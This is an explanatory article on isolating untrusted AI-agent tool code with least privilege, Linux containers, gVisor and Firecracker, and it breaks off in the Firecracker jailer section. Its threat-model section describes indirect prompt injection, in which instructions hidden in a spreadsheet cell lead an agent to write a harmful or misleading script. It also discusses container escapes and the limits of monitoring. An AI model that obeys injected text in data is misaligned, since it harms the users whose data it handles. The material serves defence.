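# Running untrusted tool code safely: least privilege, gVisor, Firecracker and process monitoring

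## What untrusted tool code is and what it can reach

Tool code is a program or function that an AI agent or service calls to do a job, such as drawing a chart or querying a database. An AI agent is essentially a language model running in a loop. It receives a goal, then picks a tool and its inputs, reads the result, and repeats until it judges the goal met. Some tools come from the company that runs the agent. Many others are plugins, packages from public collections, or programs on a stranger's server that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools. Increasingly, the model also writes tool code itself, just before it runs.

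In all these cases the operator may be running code that nobody on its side has read. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a style of programming in which developers judge model-written code by watching what it does rather than by reading it line by line, while the agent sets up the environment and runs the programs. That may be a reasonable way to get a chart quickly, but it means much of the protection has to come from the environment where the code runs.

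The problem is much older than AI agents. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls it "confinement": letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. The usual solution today is a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. The host is the machine and operating system that sandboxes run on.

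A hosted tool might draw charts by running a Python script on a spreadsheet that a user uploads, then returning an image. In normal use, this takes one process (one running program) that reads one file, writes one image of less than 1 MB, uses no network and ends within 2 seconds. Few useful programs need so little, so it is easy to see how much more access a computer gives the script by default than it needs.

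### Four ways tool code goes wrong

Tool code can be malicious from the start. An attacker might publish a charting package that secretly copies files, or give a harmful package nearly the same name as a popular one so that people who mistype the name install it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a paper on securing agents that manage computing clusters, includes lookalike MCP servers among the threats.

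Code that is harmless when the operator adopts it can also become dangerous later, through an update or a package it depends on, so even a careful review of one version is weak evidence that later versions are safe. A US Joint Staff brochure from February 2000 already listed tampering with software at the factory or during distribution as a separate class of attack. The risk is greater with remote tools, because whoever controls an MCP server can change its descriptions and responses at any time without the operator installing anything.

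Ordinary bugs can harm other customers on the machine as much as sabotage would. A chart script may contain a loop that never ends, or load a huge spreadsheet and use all the machine's memory. Podala Narasimha includes such "benign failure" in the same threat model as the attacks, with the example of an agent whose repair routine repeatedly restarts a service.

The remaining failure is what security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Language models do not reliably tell instructions apart from data, so hostile text that an agent merely reads can change what the agent does next. The text might be in a web page, a support ticket or a tool's description. For the chart tool, it could be a sentence in a spreadsheet cell, which the model reads before writing the script. The model may then write a script that does what the attacker wanted. The user who uploaded the file may not know this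 has happened, particularly if the spreadsheet came from someone else.

These failures have different remedies at the source (vetting authors, pinning versions, testing, filtering text), all of them imperfect. Podala Narasimha therefore makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that once an injection succeeds, the attacker fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what inputs. The paper argues for a design but reports no measurements of how well it works. The assumption is still useful in practice, because an operator who plans for a hostile script doesn't have to work out in advance whether the script will be malicious, tampered with, steered or just badly written.

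### Processes, the kernel and system calls

A script's power over a machine depends on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and processes. A process can do arithmetic in its own memory without the kernel. It must make a system call, a request to the kernel, to do nearly anything else, such as open a file, send data over a network or start another process.

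The processor enforces this division. Saltzer and Schroeder described the arrangement in 1975, and in outline it still holds. The processor keeps a marker that shows whether the running program is privileged. Ordinary programs run with the marker off and can turn it on only through an operation that, in the same step, hands control to the supervisor program (today's kernel) at an entry point fixed in advance. An ordinary program can therefore request an action, but the kernel's code determines what happens.

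The chart job reaches the kernel as a series of such requests: open the spreadsheet, read it, allocate memory, create an image file, write to it, and exit. Python makes many more as it starts up, mostly to load its libraries.

By default, the kernel bases a process's access largely on the user account it runs under, which is a very coarse test. Suppose the chart script runs under the same account as the web service around it. The script needs only one file, but the kernel will let it read the thousands of files that the service can read, which may include other customers' uploads and the keys to the service's database. The kernel will usually let the script connect to the internet as well. The script doesn't need to exploit a software flaw to do any of this.

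Untrusted code can also reach the kernel through system calls. Linux has about 400 of them, and most programs use less than 10%, according to *Containers as an illusion*, a talk by the maintainer of the Linux manual pages (Kerrisk, 2022). The chart script doesn't need the rest, but a hostile script can still call them and look for bugs in the kernel code that handles them. All the code and interfaces that untrusted code can reach and might exploit are called the attack surface.

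### How Linux builds a container

The most common way to narrow a program's access on Linux is to run it in a container, a group of processes that has a restricted view of the system but still uses the host's kernel. Kerrisk describes this as an illusion in which the processes appear to have a machine to themselves, though hundreds of other containers may be running beside them. Software such as Docker creates containers from several kernel features, four of which matter most here.

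- Namespaces limit what a process can see, by giving a group of processes its own version of something that the whole system normally shares.
- Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory, processor time and other resources a group of processes can use.
- Capabilities split the power of root, the all-powerful administrator account, into pieces, so that a process can hold one without the rest.
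- Seccomp filters check each system call that a process makes, and can refuse the call or kill the process.

The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types of namespace, including those for process numbers, network devices, user accounts and the arrangement of file systems. Kerrisk demonstrated the one for process numbers by starting a shell (a program that runs typed commands) in a new namespace. Inside, the shell was process 1, and processes outside the namespace were invisible. The same shell was visible from the host as process 22645, so this type of namespace hides the host's processes from a container but doesn't hide the container's processes from the host.

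Control groups limit the resources that a group of processes can use. When Kerrisk set a limit of half a processor and ran a program under it that did nothing but consume processor time, the program's use soon settled at 50%. Adding a second such program to the group brought each of them down to 25%. Under a limit of ten threads (a thread is a single line of execution, and every process has at least one), a shell that tried to start 20 background processes started nine and then got an error. Linux man-pages' *cgroups(7)* describes control groups as a way to monitor resource use as well as limit it, and the monitoring is useful to anyone watching for trouble.

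Namespaces limit where a process can use its capabilities. Linux had 41 capabilities at the time of Kerrisk's talk, and a process can hold all of them inside a user namespace while remaining an ordinary user outside it. In another demonstration, such a process could change the hostname in its own namespace but could not create a network device, because the network still belonged to the host.

Seccomp is the feature that deals most directly with those 400 system calls. A seccomp filter can check a call's number and the values passed with it, but if a value points to somewhere in memory, the filter can't read what is stored there. File names are passed this way, so a filter can stop a process from opening any files, but other features are needed to allow the spreadsheet and refuse the file next to it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that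 "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and offers the filter as one tool for people who build sandboxes.

### One kernel under every container

Namespaces, control groups, capabilities and seccomp are parts of the kernel, and a container has no kernel of its own. Broadcom's *Impact of CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) on Container Images and Bitnami Secure Images* explains that a container image, the package of files a container starts from, neither includes nor controls the kernel it runs on. Red Hat's *Chapter 8. Linux Capabilities and Seccomp* notes that a process inside namespaces can still reach the host's kernel. If a bug lets a process take control of that kernel, nothing enforces these restrictions any longer, and the process can reach the host and every other container on it. Gaining access that a sandbox was meant to deny is called an escape.

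Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, because every shared part is a possible path between users. They called this principle least common mechanism. It applies to the kernel, which is one of the most widely shared parts of a computer.

For example, on April 29, 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw called Copy Fail that affected Linux kernels going back to about 2017. According to Docker (2026), containers with default settings had no protection against it, and its effects could spread to the host and other containers. A working exploit was public before many Linux distributions had a fix. As a stopgap, Docker tightened its default system call filter, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. It then switched to a narrower filter backed by separate access rules in the kernel, but still called the kernel update "the real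 fix".

The Linux kernel has had many flaws that let attackers gain root access. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) has nine entries dated between May 18 and July 7. All nine had public exploit code and patches, and attackers were actively exploiting two. Unpatched systems can remain at risk years after a fix comes out. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* warns that attackers are still exploiting a flaw that was fixed in 2022. That flaw was in control groups, a kernel feature used to build containers, and it let code escape from them.

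Google Cloud's *GKE* security bulletins (2026), which cover its service for running customers' containers, advise against relying on containers as a security boundary because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common". The mechanisms that containers are built from can still offer some protection. For one of the kernel flaws that Google announced in May, the default seccomp profile protected every Autopilot cluster, the kind that Google manages more fully. But that protection depended on the flaw needing system calls that the profile blocks.

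The bulletins recommend GKE Sandbox, which uses gVisor, a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host's kernel. Firecracker instead gives each job a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Google reported that Copy Fail and the other kernel flaws it announced that spring did not affect containers in GKE Sandbox. Stronger isolation prevents a large class of failures, but not all of them. A set of flaws in containerd, the host program that manages containers, followed in June, and GKE Sandbox did not protect against the ones that could compromise the host, though an attacker first needed permission to create containers on the cluster. Virtual machines are also at risk, as one entry in UW–Madison's tracker concerns KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs them.

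### Least privilege and defence in depth

Any barrier around untrusted code may fail, so it matters a great deal what the code could then reach. Least privilege means giving each program only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that if a privilege is misused, there are fewer programs to investigate.

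"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" pairs least privilege with a rule that programs should start with no access and be granted permissions, rather than start with full access and have exceptions listed. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an operator forgets to grant a chart tool access to its spreadsheet, the tool fails at once and somebody fixes it. But when access is allowed by default, nobody notices that an operator forgot to block the database keys, because the charts still come out correctly.

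A more recent rule of thumb is that serious harm typically needs three things together: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate outward or change something. The programmer Simon Willison popularised this observation, and Meta turned it into a rule for agents. Podala Narasimha builds on it, arguing that removing any one of the three sharply limits what a successful injection can do. The chart tool can't avoid untrusted input, because the spreadsheet is its input, and the spreadsheet may well be confidential. But the tool doesn't need a network connection, so that is the obvious thing to remove.

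Defence in depth means using several protections, so that the failure of one does not expose everything. The Joint Staff brochure of 2000 is an early statement of the idea for computer networks. Its model is the medieval castle, with successive walls and ditches, and towers from which the defenders could fight back. Its most useful point is that the same method may defeat several barriers of the same type, so the strengths of one safeguard should cover the weaknesses of another. The US National Security Agency's *Defense in Depth*, an undated paper from around the same time, also recommends that each layer present a different obstacle, because even the best products have weaknesses and an adversary will eventually find one.

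When one Linux container runs inside another, both depend on the same kernel, so a single kernel bug could defeat both. Blocking the network outside the sandbox adds an independent layer of defense, provided that the block does not depend on that kernel.

### Preventing harm, limiting it and noticing it

The National Security Agency paper also advises organisations to "Protect, Detect, and React", which means expecting some attacks to succeed. For tool code, it helps to separate three goals. Preventing harm means making the bad action impossible: the chart script has no route to the internet, so it cannot send the spreadsheet anywhere. Limiting harm means that a failure does little damage, for instance because the sandbox holds one customer's file and no keys, and the operator destroys it after every job. Noticing harm means that somebody learns of the failure in time to act.

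A single feature can do more than one of these jobs, depending on its settings. A seccomp filter can block a system call, which is prevention, or report it to a supervising process, which is detection. But doing one job doesn't remove the need for the others. A memory limit keeps a runaway script from using up memory that other programs need, but it doesn't stop the script from reading a file, and an alert about a stolen key doesn't undo the theft.

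Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of the idea that a system could reliably record break-ins instead of preventing them. They compared it to putting a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can still take the papers but leaves visible damage. A computer break-in usually causes no physical damage, and a clever intruder can erase the records. A monitor is therefore most useful where the code it watches cannot reach it.

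The chart tool is among the easiest tool code to monitor. A second process, an attempted network connection, a 40 MB output file or a job still running after a minute would each be clearly abnormal, and the operator could spot any of them without understanding the script. Abnormal behavior is harder to define for a general-purpose coding agent, which downloads packages and starts dozens of processes in normal use. Even for the chart tool, monitoring the process doesn't show whether the chart is right. A script that plots the wrong column, or that follows a malicious instruction in a cell of the input file to leave out the bad quarters, still reads one file, writes one small image and finishes on time.

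## gVisor: a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

Google built gVisor to isolate its own production services and released it as open-source software in 2018. Its developers describe it as an application kernel, meaning a program that does a kernel's work for the code inside a sandbox while the host treats it as an ordinary process. A chart script inside gVisor can open files and start processes much as it would on Linux, but gVisor's own code carries out those requests. InfoQ (2018) called this the key difference from other container technology. In October 2026, gVisor's developers announced that they were donating the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation.

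Many of the companies that run other people's code, or code written by a model, now use gVisor. According to gVisor's list of users, Google runs millions of sandboxes a day, including those behind its Cloud Run and App Engine hosting services. Anthropic uses gVisor to contain code run within claude.ai, and OpenAI uses it for "some higher-risk tasks" such as code execution. Snowflake runs its customers' Python functions in it. Grist, which combines spreadsheets with a database, uses it to isolate documents from each other and from the network, which is close to what the chart tool needs. Wide use is good evidence that ordinary programs work on gVisor, but much weaker evidence that gVisor withstands attack.

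### The Sentry and the Gofer

gVisor uses several host processes to run a sandbox. The largest component is the Sentry, the kernel, which handles system calls, memory and processes for the tool. A process called the Gofer runs outside the sandbox and provides access to files. Each sandbox has its own Sentry, and each container inside it normally has its own Gofer. A program called runsc starts these processes. It follows the same standard as runc, the program that usually starts Linux containers, so Docker and Kubernetes can use it in runc's place.

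In a post about file access, gVisor (2023) traces the two-process design to Google's internal services. Those services needed files from remote storage, which required secret keys. The Sentry shares its execution context with the untrusted program, so the designers assumed that an attacker might take it over and did not give it the keys. They applied least privilege to the sandbox itself by giving that access to the Gofer instead.

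### Following one file-open request

When the chart script opens `sales.xlsx`, gVisor has to intercept the request before the host's kernel acts on it. It has several mechanisms for this, which the project calls platforms.

*Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) describes gVisor's default platform, systrap, which uses seccomp to redirect system calls to gVisor's own kernel, the Sentry, instead of just blocking them. gVisor puts a very restrictive seccomp filter on the tool's process, along with a small piece of code called a signal handler and some memory that the process shares with the Sentry. When the script makes a system call, the filter stops the host's kernel from carrying it out, and the kernel sends the process a signal instead. The signal starts the handler, which writes the details of the call into the shared memory for the Sentry to read.

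Sending a signal for every call is slow, so systrap has a shortcut on x86 processors, the type in most servers. Programs on these processors often make a system call with a pair of instructions that takes up seven bytes, just enough room for a jump instruction. Once the handler encounters such a pair, gVisor can overwrite it with a jump to code that contacts the Sentry directly, so the script skips the signal the next time it reaches that point. The shortcut doesn't weaken the barrier, because the filter still applies to any call that doesn't use it.

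The alternative is the KVM platform, which relies on the processor's support for virtual machines. The Sentry then acts as both the guest's operating system and the virtual machine monitor (VMM), the host program that sets up a virtual machine. The script runs inside the virtual machine with the privileges of an ordinary program, but no second copy of Linux boots. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on physical servers and systrap inside a rented virtual machine, where a second layer of virtualization would slow KVM down. An older platform, which the project no longer supports, used ptrace, a Linux facility mainly for debugging, to pause the process at each system call and hand control to the Sentry. It ran almost anywhere but was slow. Systrap replaced it as the default in mid-2023.

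Whichever platform intercepts the call, the Sentry has to open the file. It works out what the file name refers to within the container's file system. Some files require nothing from the host. Linux generates the contents of the `/proc` directory, which describes running processes, whenever a program reads it, and the Sentry does the same with its own information. The spreadsheet is a real file on the host's disk, so the Sentry cannot open it by itself.

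By default, it gets that help through a feature called directfs. When the sandbox starts, the Gofer assembles the container's file system and gives the Sentry a file descriptor (a reference to something already open) for each directory tree the container may use. The Sentry then calls `openat` on the host's kernel to open `sales.xlsx` relative to one of those descriptors, reads the spreadsheet and passes the contents to the script. A seccomp rule requires the call to refuse symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. The Sentry sees the host's file system as an empty directory, so it has no path to the database keys elsewhere on the machine.

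An operator can also turn directfs off. According to gVisor's *Filesystem* page, the Sentry then runs with a stricter filter and fewer capabilities, can't perform file operations on the host, and has to send each one to the Gofer. This is safer but slower. Directfs gives the Sentry the Gofer's power to override some file permission checks, and the developers write in the 2023 post that it "increased our dependence on Linux's filesystem isolation protections". In the same post, a simple test that repeatedly looked up a file's details ran more than twice as fast with directfs on.

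Dangerzone's *Commit graph* (2024) shows developers choosing the stricter setting, with directfs off. Dangerzone converts suspicious documents into safe PDFs, and they made this choice because speed matters little for that job. In October 2024 they had to turn directfs back on because the change caused trouble on Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, but they turned it off again three weeks later. The stricter setting could also be reasonable for a chart tool that runs for two seconds, if the tool still finishes on time.

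The script only reads Python's libraries, so the operator can pack them into a read-only disk image in the EROFS format, which gVisor maps into the Sentry's memory. Reading a library then needs no file calls to the host. If the container uses no other host directories, it doesn't need a Gofer either. By default, when the script changes its root file system, gVisor stores the changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files as they were.

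### Which calls reach the host

The Sentry handles many of the script's system calls without making any call to the host. gVisor's introduction for security researchers gives the example of `getpid`, which returns a process's own ID. The Sentry looks up the ID in its own process table. The processes in that table exist only inside the Sentry, so a list of the host's processes won't show them.

For other calls, the Sentry makes one or more different calls on the host. For example, if one process in the sandbox waits for data from another, the Sentry may call `futex` on the host to put a thread to sleep until the data arrives. The script never chooses this call or its values. This matters because attacks on a kernel often depend on passing unusual values to a particular call.

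gVisor's *Security Model* lists the kinds of host calls that the Sentry can make: copying and closing file descriptors, coordinating threads, setting timers and managing signals, as well as reading and writing files it already has open. Opening files is on the list only with directfs, and creating network sockets (the endpoints of connections) only if the operator chooses to use the host's network stack. The exact rules are in a part of the source code called gVisor's *package config*, which builds them from the sandbox's settings, so no single number holds for every sandbox.

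Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, found that the filter on a default installation allowed 84 of Linux's roughly 400 host calls. They also recorded the calls gVisor made: running a trivial command 100 times used 33 different calls, and loading two large Python data libraries 100 times used 41. The second test resembles the start of a chart job, so even a fairly heavy Python script seems to use only about half of the calls the filter allows. The test still made about 1.3 million host calls in total. gVisor greatly reduces the variety of requests that reach the host's kernel, which is what matters for the attack surface, but the number of requests can still be large.

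### The built-in network stack

A network stack is the code that turns a program's data into packets and manages its connections. On Linux it's part of the kernel, and a process can reach a lot of it through ordinary system calls. gVisor runs its own network stack, called Netstack, inside the Sentry. Manning (2022) explains in *How we Eliminated 99% of gVisor Networking Memory Allocations* that Netstack processes all packets itself and needs only a few input and output calls from the host to provide almost complete networking.

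When a tool connects to a web server, Netstack sets up the connection, builds the packets and writes them to a virtual network device, so the host only has to forward them. The Sentry's filter normally blocks the host's `connect` call, but the tool can still use `connect` because its call runs entirely within the Sentry.

An operator can switch to the host's network stack, which exposes more of the host's kernel, or turn networking off, which suits the chart tool. If a tool needs a network, Netstack doesn't restrict which addresses it can contact. According to gVisor's documentation, that is left to network rules applied to the container from outside. Without those rules, Netstack still protects the host kernel's network code, but the tool can send a customer's spreadsheet anywhere the network allows.

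### Why this shrinks the attack surface

An ordinary container depends on the host's kernel and needs a system call filter tailored to its program. A filter that allows only the calls one chart script needs can be very tight. But the operators of a general-purpose service don't know in advance which calls its tools will need, and a filter loose enough for all of them leaves most of the kernel exposed. gVisor instead gives the tool a broad set of system calls and puts a narrow filter around the Sentry. gVisor's developers can write that filter once, because they know which calls the Sentry makes.

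The design assumes that the Sentry and Linux rarely have the same bug, because gVisor implements each call it supports separately and shares no code with Linux. To reach the host, an attacker would generally need one flaw to take over the Sentry and another in the small part of the host that the Sentry can still use. Copy Fail, the Linux flaw from April 2026, is in cryptography code that programs reach through a special type of socket. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list it among the kernel flaws that largely don't apply to gVisor, because the Sentry doesn't forward that type of socket request to the host.

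The Sentry is also safer because it is written in Go. Linux is mostly written in C, where a program can easily write past the end of a block of memory or use memory after releasing it, and many serious kernel flaws come from such mistakes. Go guards against both automatically. Go code can bypass these protections, so the project keeps any code that does so in specially named files, where reviewers can find it, and bans C code from the Sentry. The project also tests the Sentry continuously by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks.

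Linux then confines the Sentry as an untrusted process. Besides the seccomp filter, the Sentry gets its own namespaces and very few capabilities, and it can't start other programs on the host. *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024) calls the filter the second layer of defence against escapes and notes that it adds overhead, because the host's kernel must check every system call the Sentry makes.

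One weakness of this design is that the Sentry is itself a big program that reimplements much of Linux, and the tool can attack it directly. *G-Fuzz* (2024), a paper on fuzzing gVisor, counted 260 supported system calls in a release from January 2021, and the project has added more since. In September 2026, it gained enough features to run systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux machines. Each addition makes gVisor more useful but also gives an attacker more code to try. Go prevents a large class of memory errors, but not mistakes in logic, such as checking the wrong permission. The case for gVisor therefore depends heavily on the second layer, so settings that loosen that layer should be used with care.

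### What gVisor does not protect

The Sentry still depends on the host kernel for scheduling, memory and storage, and the platforms depend on it to intercept calls. gVisor supports graphics processors (GPUs) by relaying requests to the driver in the host's kernel, according to the project's home page, *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. A tool with GPU access can therefore reach host code that the chart tool can't, so an operator shouldn't assume that both have the same protection.

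gVisor also has no effect on access that the operator has granted. If someone takes over the chart script, they get the spreadsheet and anything else in the sandbox. The project's documentation recommends separate sandboxes for different customers for this reason. Nor can gVisor help if a flaw in containerd lets an attacker start a container without gVisor at all.

gVisor also doesn't itself protect against hardware side channels, which are attacks that infer secret data from effects such as timing. The best-known example is Spectre, a family of processor flaws. gVisor intercepts the tool's system calls, but the tool otherwise uses the processor directly, so protection has to come from the hardware and the host's kernel. Side channels can also arise in software. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) reports that data can still leak through the host's shared file cache, because gVisor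 doesn't necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host.

The Sentry also reveals a little about the host machine. In 28 checks for host information, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that gVisor leaked two items: the host's total memory and the product name stored in its firmware. Neither gives a tool access to anything, but hostile code could use the product name to work out which cloud provider it's running on.

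The operator still needs control groups on the host to limit the resources that bugs such as endless loops can consume. According to gVisor's *Applications* page, programs can create control groups inside a sandbox, but gVisor doesn't enforce their limits. The host can cap the sandbox as a whole, but if two tools share it, one can starve the other of resources. Running each tool in its own sandbox avoids this.

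### Where gVisor differs from Linux

gVisor lacks some Linux features and supports others only in part. It turns off io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, by default, and supports only its basic operations even when it is turned on. It supports only part of iptables, which sets network rules, and a tool can't run its own KVM virtual machines inside the sandbox. Most programs still work, because language libraries usually try an older call when a newer one is missing. The chart script should run unmodified.

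Tencent has published the most detailed test of how much these differences matter. Its engineers wrote on gVisor's blog in April 2026 that they run millions of sandboxes a day to train AI agents on programming tasks. They ran 74,379 test cases from ten datasets in both ordinary containers and gVisor. In ordinary containers, 86.78% passed. In gVisor, 85.18% passed at first and 86.91% after fixes. The final results suggest that the remaining gap is small for this type of work, though gVisor's lead is too slight to suggest that it runs programs more correctly than Linux does.

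Individual datasets differed from the average. In one dataset of 89 cases, all passed in ordinary containers, but five failed in gVisor before the fixes and two still failed afterwards. A baseline was also necessary, because about 13% of the cases in Tencent's comparison failed even without gVisor, often due to faulty tests or missing software. Someone who tested only in gVisor could easily have blamed the sandbox for these failures.

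Tencent's engineers noticed high processor use across a cluster and traced it to tmux, a program for managing terminal sessions. It used 96.6% of a processor core in gVisor and almost nothing in an ordinary container, because gVisor handled one system call slightly differently from Linux. A monitor that looks for unusual processor use could easily have flagged this harmless program. Other programs failed because gVisor's slower system calls exposed existing timing bugs. Google Cloud also lists differences from Linux and slower system calls as gVisor's two main downsides, and says the slowdown depends more on the number of calls than on the amount of data.

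### Published security flaws

gVisor has few entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found three in the two years to May 2026, and classed none as an escape. They found only one escape in the project's history, from 2018. The part that failed was the Sentry's seccomp filter, which allowed a call for renaming files on the host.

Two of the three recent flaws leaked information. One was in the network stack, where weak hashing and overly short secret values could reveal a machine's local address and an identifier that lasts until the machine restarts. The CVE entry credits Inon Kaplan, Ron Even and Amit Klein, who published their study of the network stack in 2025 as *You Can Rand but You Can't Hide*. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites that study while arguing that existing sandboxes are not enough to contain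 AI agents. A leaked identifier is rather weak support for that argument, though the argument may be right. The finding is more relevant to privacy, because it could help someone track a machine.

The third flaw was in runsc. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-2713* describes it as incorrect handling of file permissions, which let unprivileged users reach restricted files. Andronchik and Lokhmakov classify it as a failure inside the sandbox that did not extend to the host. The filter gap, the weak hashing and the permission error are all mistakes in logic or design. None is the kind of memory error that Go is meant to prevent, as one would expect if Go works as intended.

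The short list of known flaws is encouraging but weak evidence, because it can mean that the code is good or that few people have looked. The study by Kaplan and his colleagues was the only academic work credited in any of the recent CVE entries for the five sandbox engines that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined. The public entries may also not cover everything researchers have found, since *G-Fuzz* reports several real vulnerabilities in a version of gVisor adapted for industry use. Fixes help only once they're installed, and some products in the comparison were more than a year behind, even though the developers of the underlying engines usually had a patch ready on the day they disclosed a flaw.

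### Switching it on in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines, lets an operator choose gVisor through a runtime class. This is a named setting that determines which program starts a container. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for managing long-running sandboxes, uses it in the ordinary way. According to Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* page, the operator first installs gVisor on the cluster and then adds one field to the description of each sandbox. For the chart tool, the relevant part would look like this, leaving out details such as the container image:

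```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1alpha1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: chart-tool
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
```

The last line selects gVisor. Without it, Kubernetes uses the cluster's default, which is usually an ordinary container. The chart tool will work just as well there, so it makes sense to have the cluster reject any untrusted tool that lacks the line.

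Agent Sandbox's instructions include a command that prints the runtime class of each running sandbox. This confirms the setting, but a more direct test is to run `dmesg`, which prints the kernel's log, inside the sandbox. If the program is running on the Sentry, the Sentry generates its own log, which starts with "Starting gVisor..." and continues with joke messages such as "Committing treasure map to memory...". The `runsc do` command is a shortcut for experiments on a single machine, but by default it lets the program read the host's entire file system, so it isn't suitable for untrusted code.

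Some features of ordinary containers don't work with gVisor. One is Kubernetes port forwarding, which connects a developer directly to a program in a container. Agent Sandbox supplies a small router to use instead. Another is AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts programs according to a written profile. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that runsc discards the AppArmor setting without an error, so an operator who adds a profile as an extra layer of protection may wrongly believe it's in force.

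## Firecracker: a small virtual machine for each job

Firecracker is an open-source program from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It runs each job in a microVM, a virtual machine with very few devices that starts fast and uses little memory. Unlike gVisor, it gives the chart script a real Linux kernel, and it treats both the script and that kernel as untrusted.

AWS built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' functions on demand and manages the servers for them. AWS has used Firecracker there since 2018. Lambda now handles more than 15 trillion function calls a month, according to AWS (2026). In June 2026, the company launched Lambda MicroVMs, a service that uses Firecracker to run code written by users or by AI.

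### How a processor runs a guest

Modern server processors have a guest mode, in which a complete operating system can run directly on the processor at close to full speed. The guest has its own kernel and its own division between privileged and ordinary programs. But the processor limits it to the memory the host has assigned, and returns control to the host whenever the guest tries certain operations, such as using a device.

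KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, assigns the guest's memory, switches the processor into guest mode and takes over when the processor leaves that mode. KVM can handle some of these exits itself, but for most devices it passes the request to the VMM, an ordinary process on the host. When the guest reads from its disk, for example, the VMM reads from a file on the host, puts the data into the guest's memory and signals the guest that the data is ready.

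The chart script's system calls therefore go to the guest's kernel, and many never involve the host. To attack the host, hostile code would have to go through KVM, the VMM's virtual devices or the parts of the host's kernel that the VMM uses. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) points out that an operator no longer has to choose between blocking system calls and letting programs work. The guest's kernel can offer all its features without exposing more of the host.

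### Why Amazon replaced QEMU

Lambda originally used containers to separate the functions of a single customer, and virtual machines to separate customers from each other. Agache and colleagues at AWS write that they were unhappy with this because containers forced them to trade security against compatibility, and functions were hard to pack efficiently into fixed-size virtual machines. They wanted a separate virtual machine for every function, with thousands on each server. The smallest functions needed only 128 MB of memory, so a server with 1 TB could hold about 8,000 of them.

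QEMU was the VMM most often used with KVM, but it is far too heavy to run for each job. It is a general-purpose program with more than 1.4 million lines of code, and it can emulate over 40 devices, including sound and video hardware. It can also need up to 270 different system calls, which leaves little for a seccomp filter to block. In the AWS team's tests, each QEMU virtual machine used about 131 MB on top of the guest's own memory. Running 8,000 small functions in separate virtual machines would therefore take another terabyte.

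AWS kept KVM and replaced QEMU with Firecracker, a much smaller VMM. AWS could leave a lot out because Lambda's guests all run Linux and rarely need special hardware. The 2020 version has no BIOS (the built-in software that normally starts a computer), can't run Windows and can't move a running virtual machine to another host.

### Small code and few devices

Firecracker's developers started with crosvm, the VMM from Google's ChromeOS, and removed much of it, including support for USB and graphics processors. By 2020, Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, including tests and automatically generated code, which was 96% fewer than QEMU. That percentage slightly overstates the difference, because both programs also depend on KVM, which adds another 120,000 lines. Firecracker is written in Rust, which, like Go, prevents most memory errors.

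The 2020 design has four kinds of virtual device: a network card, a disk, a serial port for text output and part of a keyboard controller. The keyboard controller takes fewer than 50 lines of code and, according to Firecracker's FAQ, is used only to stop the microVM. The disk takes around 1,400 lines, the most of any device for which Agache and colleagues give a size.

Firecracker also handles files differently from gVisor. It gives the guest a block device, which is a long row of numbered blocks of data, and the guest's own kernel works out which blocks make up `sales.xlsx`. The designers chose this for security, because file systems are large and complex, and a guest that can only ask for blocks never reaches the host's file system code directly.

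The list of devices has grown since then. By April 2026, the FAQ listed six. The additions were a memory balloon, which lets the host reclaim memory from a guest, and vsock, a direct channel between programs in the guest and on the host. The FAQ omitted two devices in Firecracker's December 2025 release notes, a persistent-memory device and one that can add memory to a running guest. An operator can leave out most of these devices, since a microVM needs only a kernel and one disk to start.

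### The control interface and the rate limiters

Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, so ordinary Linux tools on the host can list or kill microVMs, although they don't show the processes inside. The operator's software controls the Firecracker process by sending HTTP requests to a socket on the host. The software chooses a kernel, attaches disks, sets the amount of memory and then starts the microVM. It can do everything except the last step in advance, which saves time when a job arrives.

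Operators can use the same interface to set rate limits on each disk and network card. Firecracker enforces these limits with a token bucket, which refills at a steady rate. Each operation uses up some tokens, and when the bucket is empty the guest has to wait. Operators can limit the number of operations and the amount of data, with separate limits for incoming and outgoing network traffic. The bucket can allow short bursts, including a single large one to speed up booting.

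These limits matter because every disk or network request also uses some of the host's processor time. Without them, a buggy chart script that writes millions of tiny pieces of data could slow down other virtual machines on the host. Agache and colleagues put the limiters in the VMM because they did not trust the guest to limit itself. They left limits on processor time to the host's control groups.

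### The jailer

Firecracker's designers assumed that a guest might one day take over the VMM through a bug. They therefore added a companion program called the jailer, which starts Firecracker inside a sandbox of its own. It uses several of the kernel features that containers are built from:

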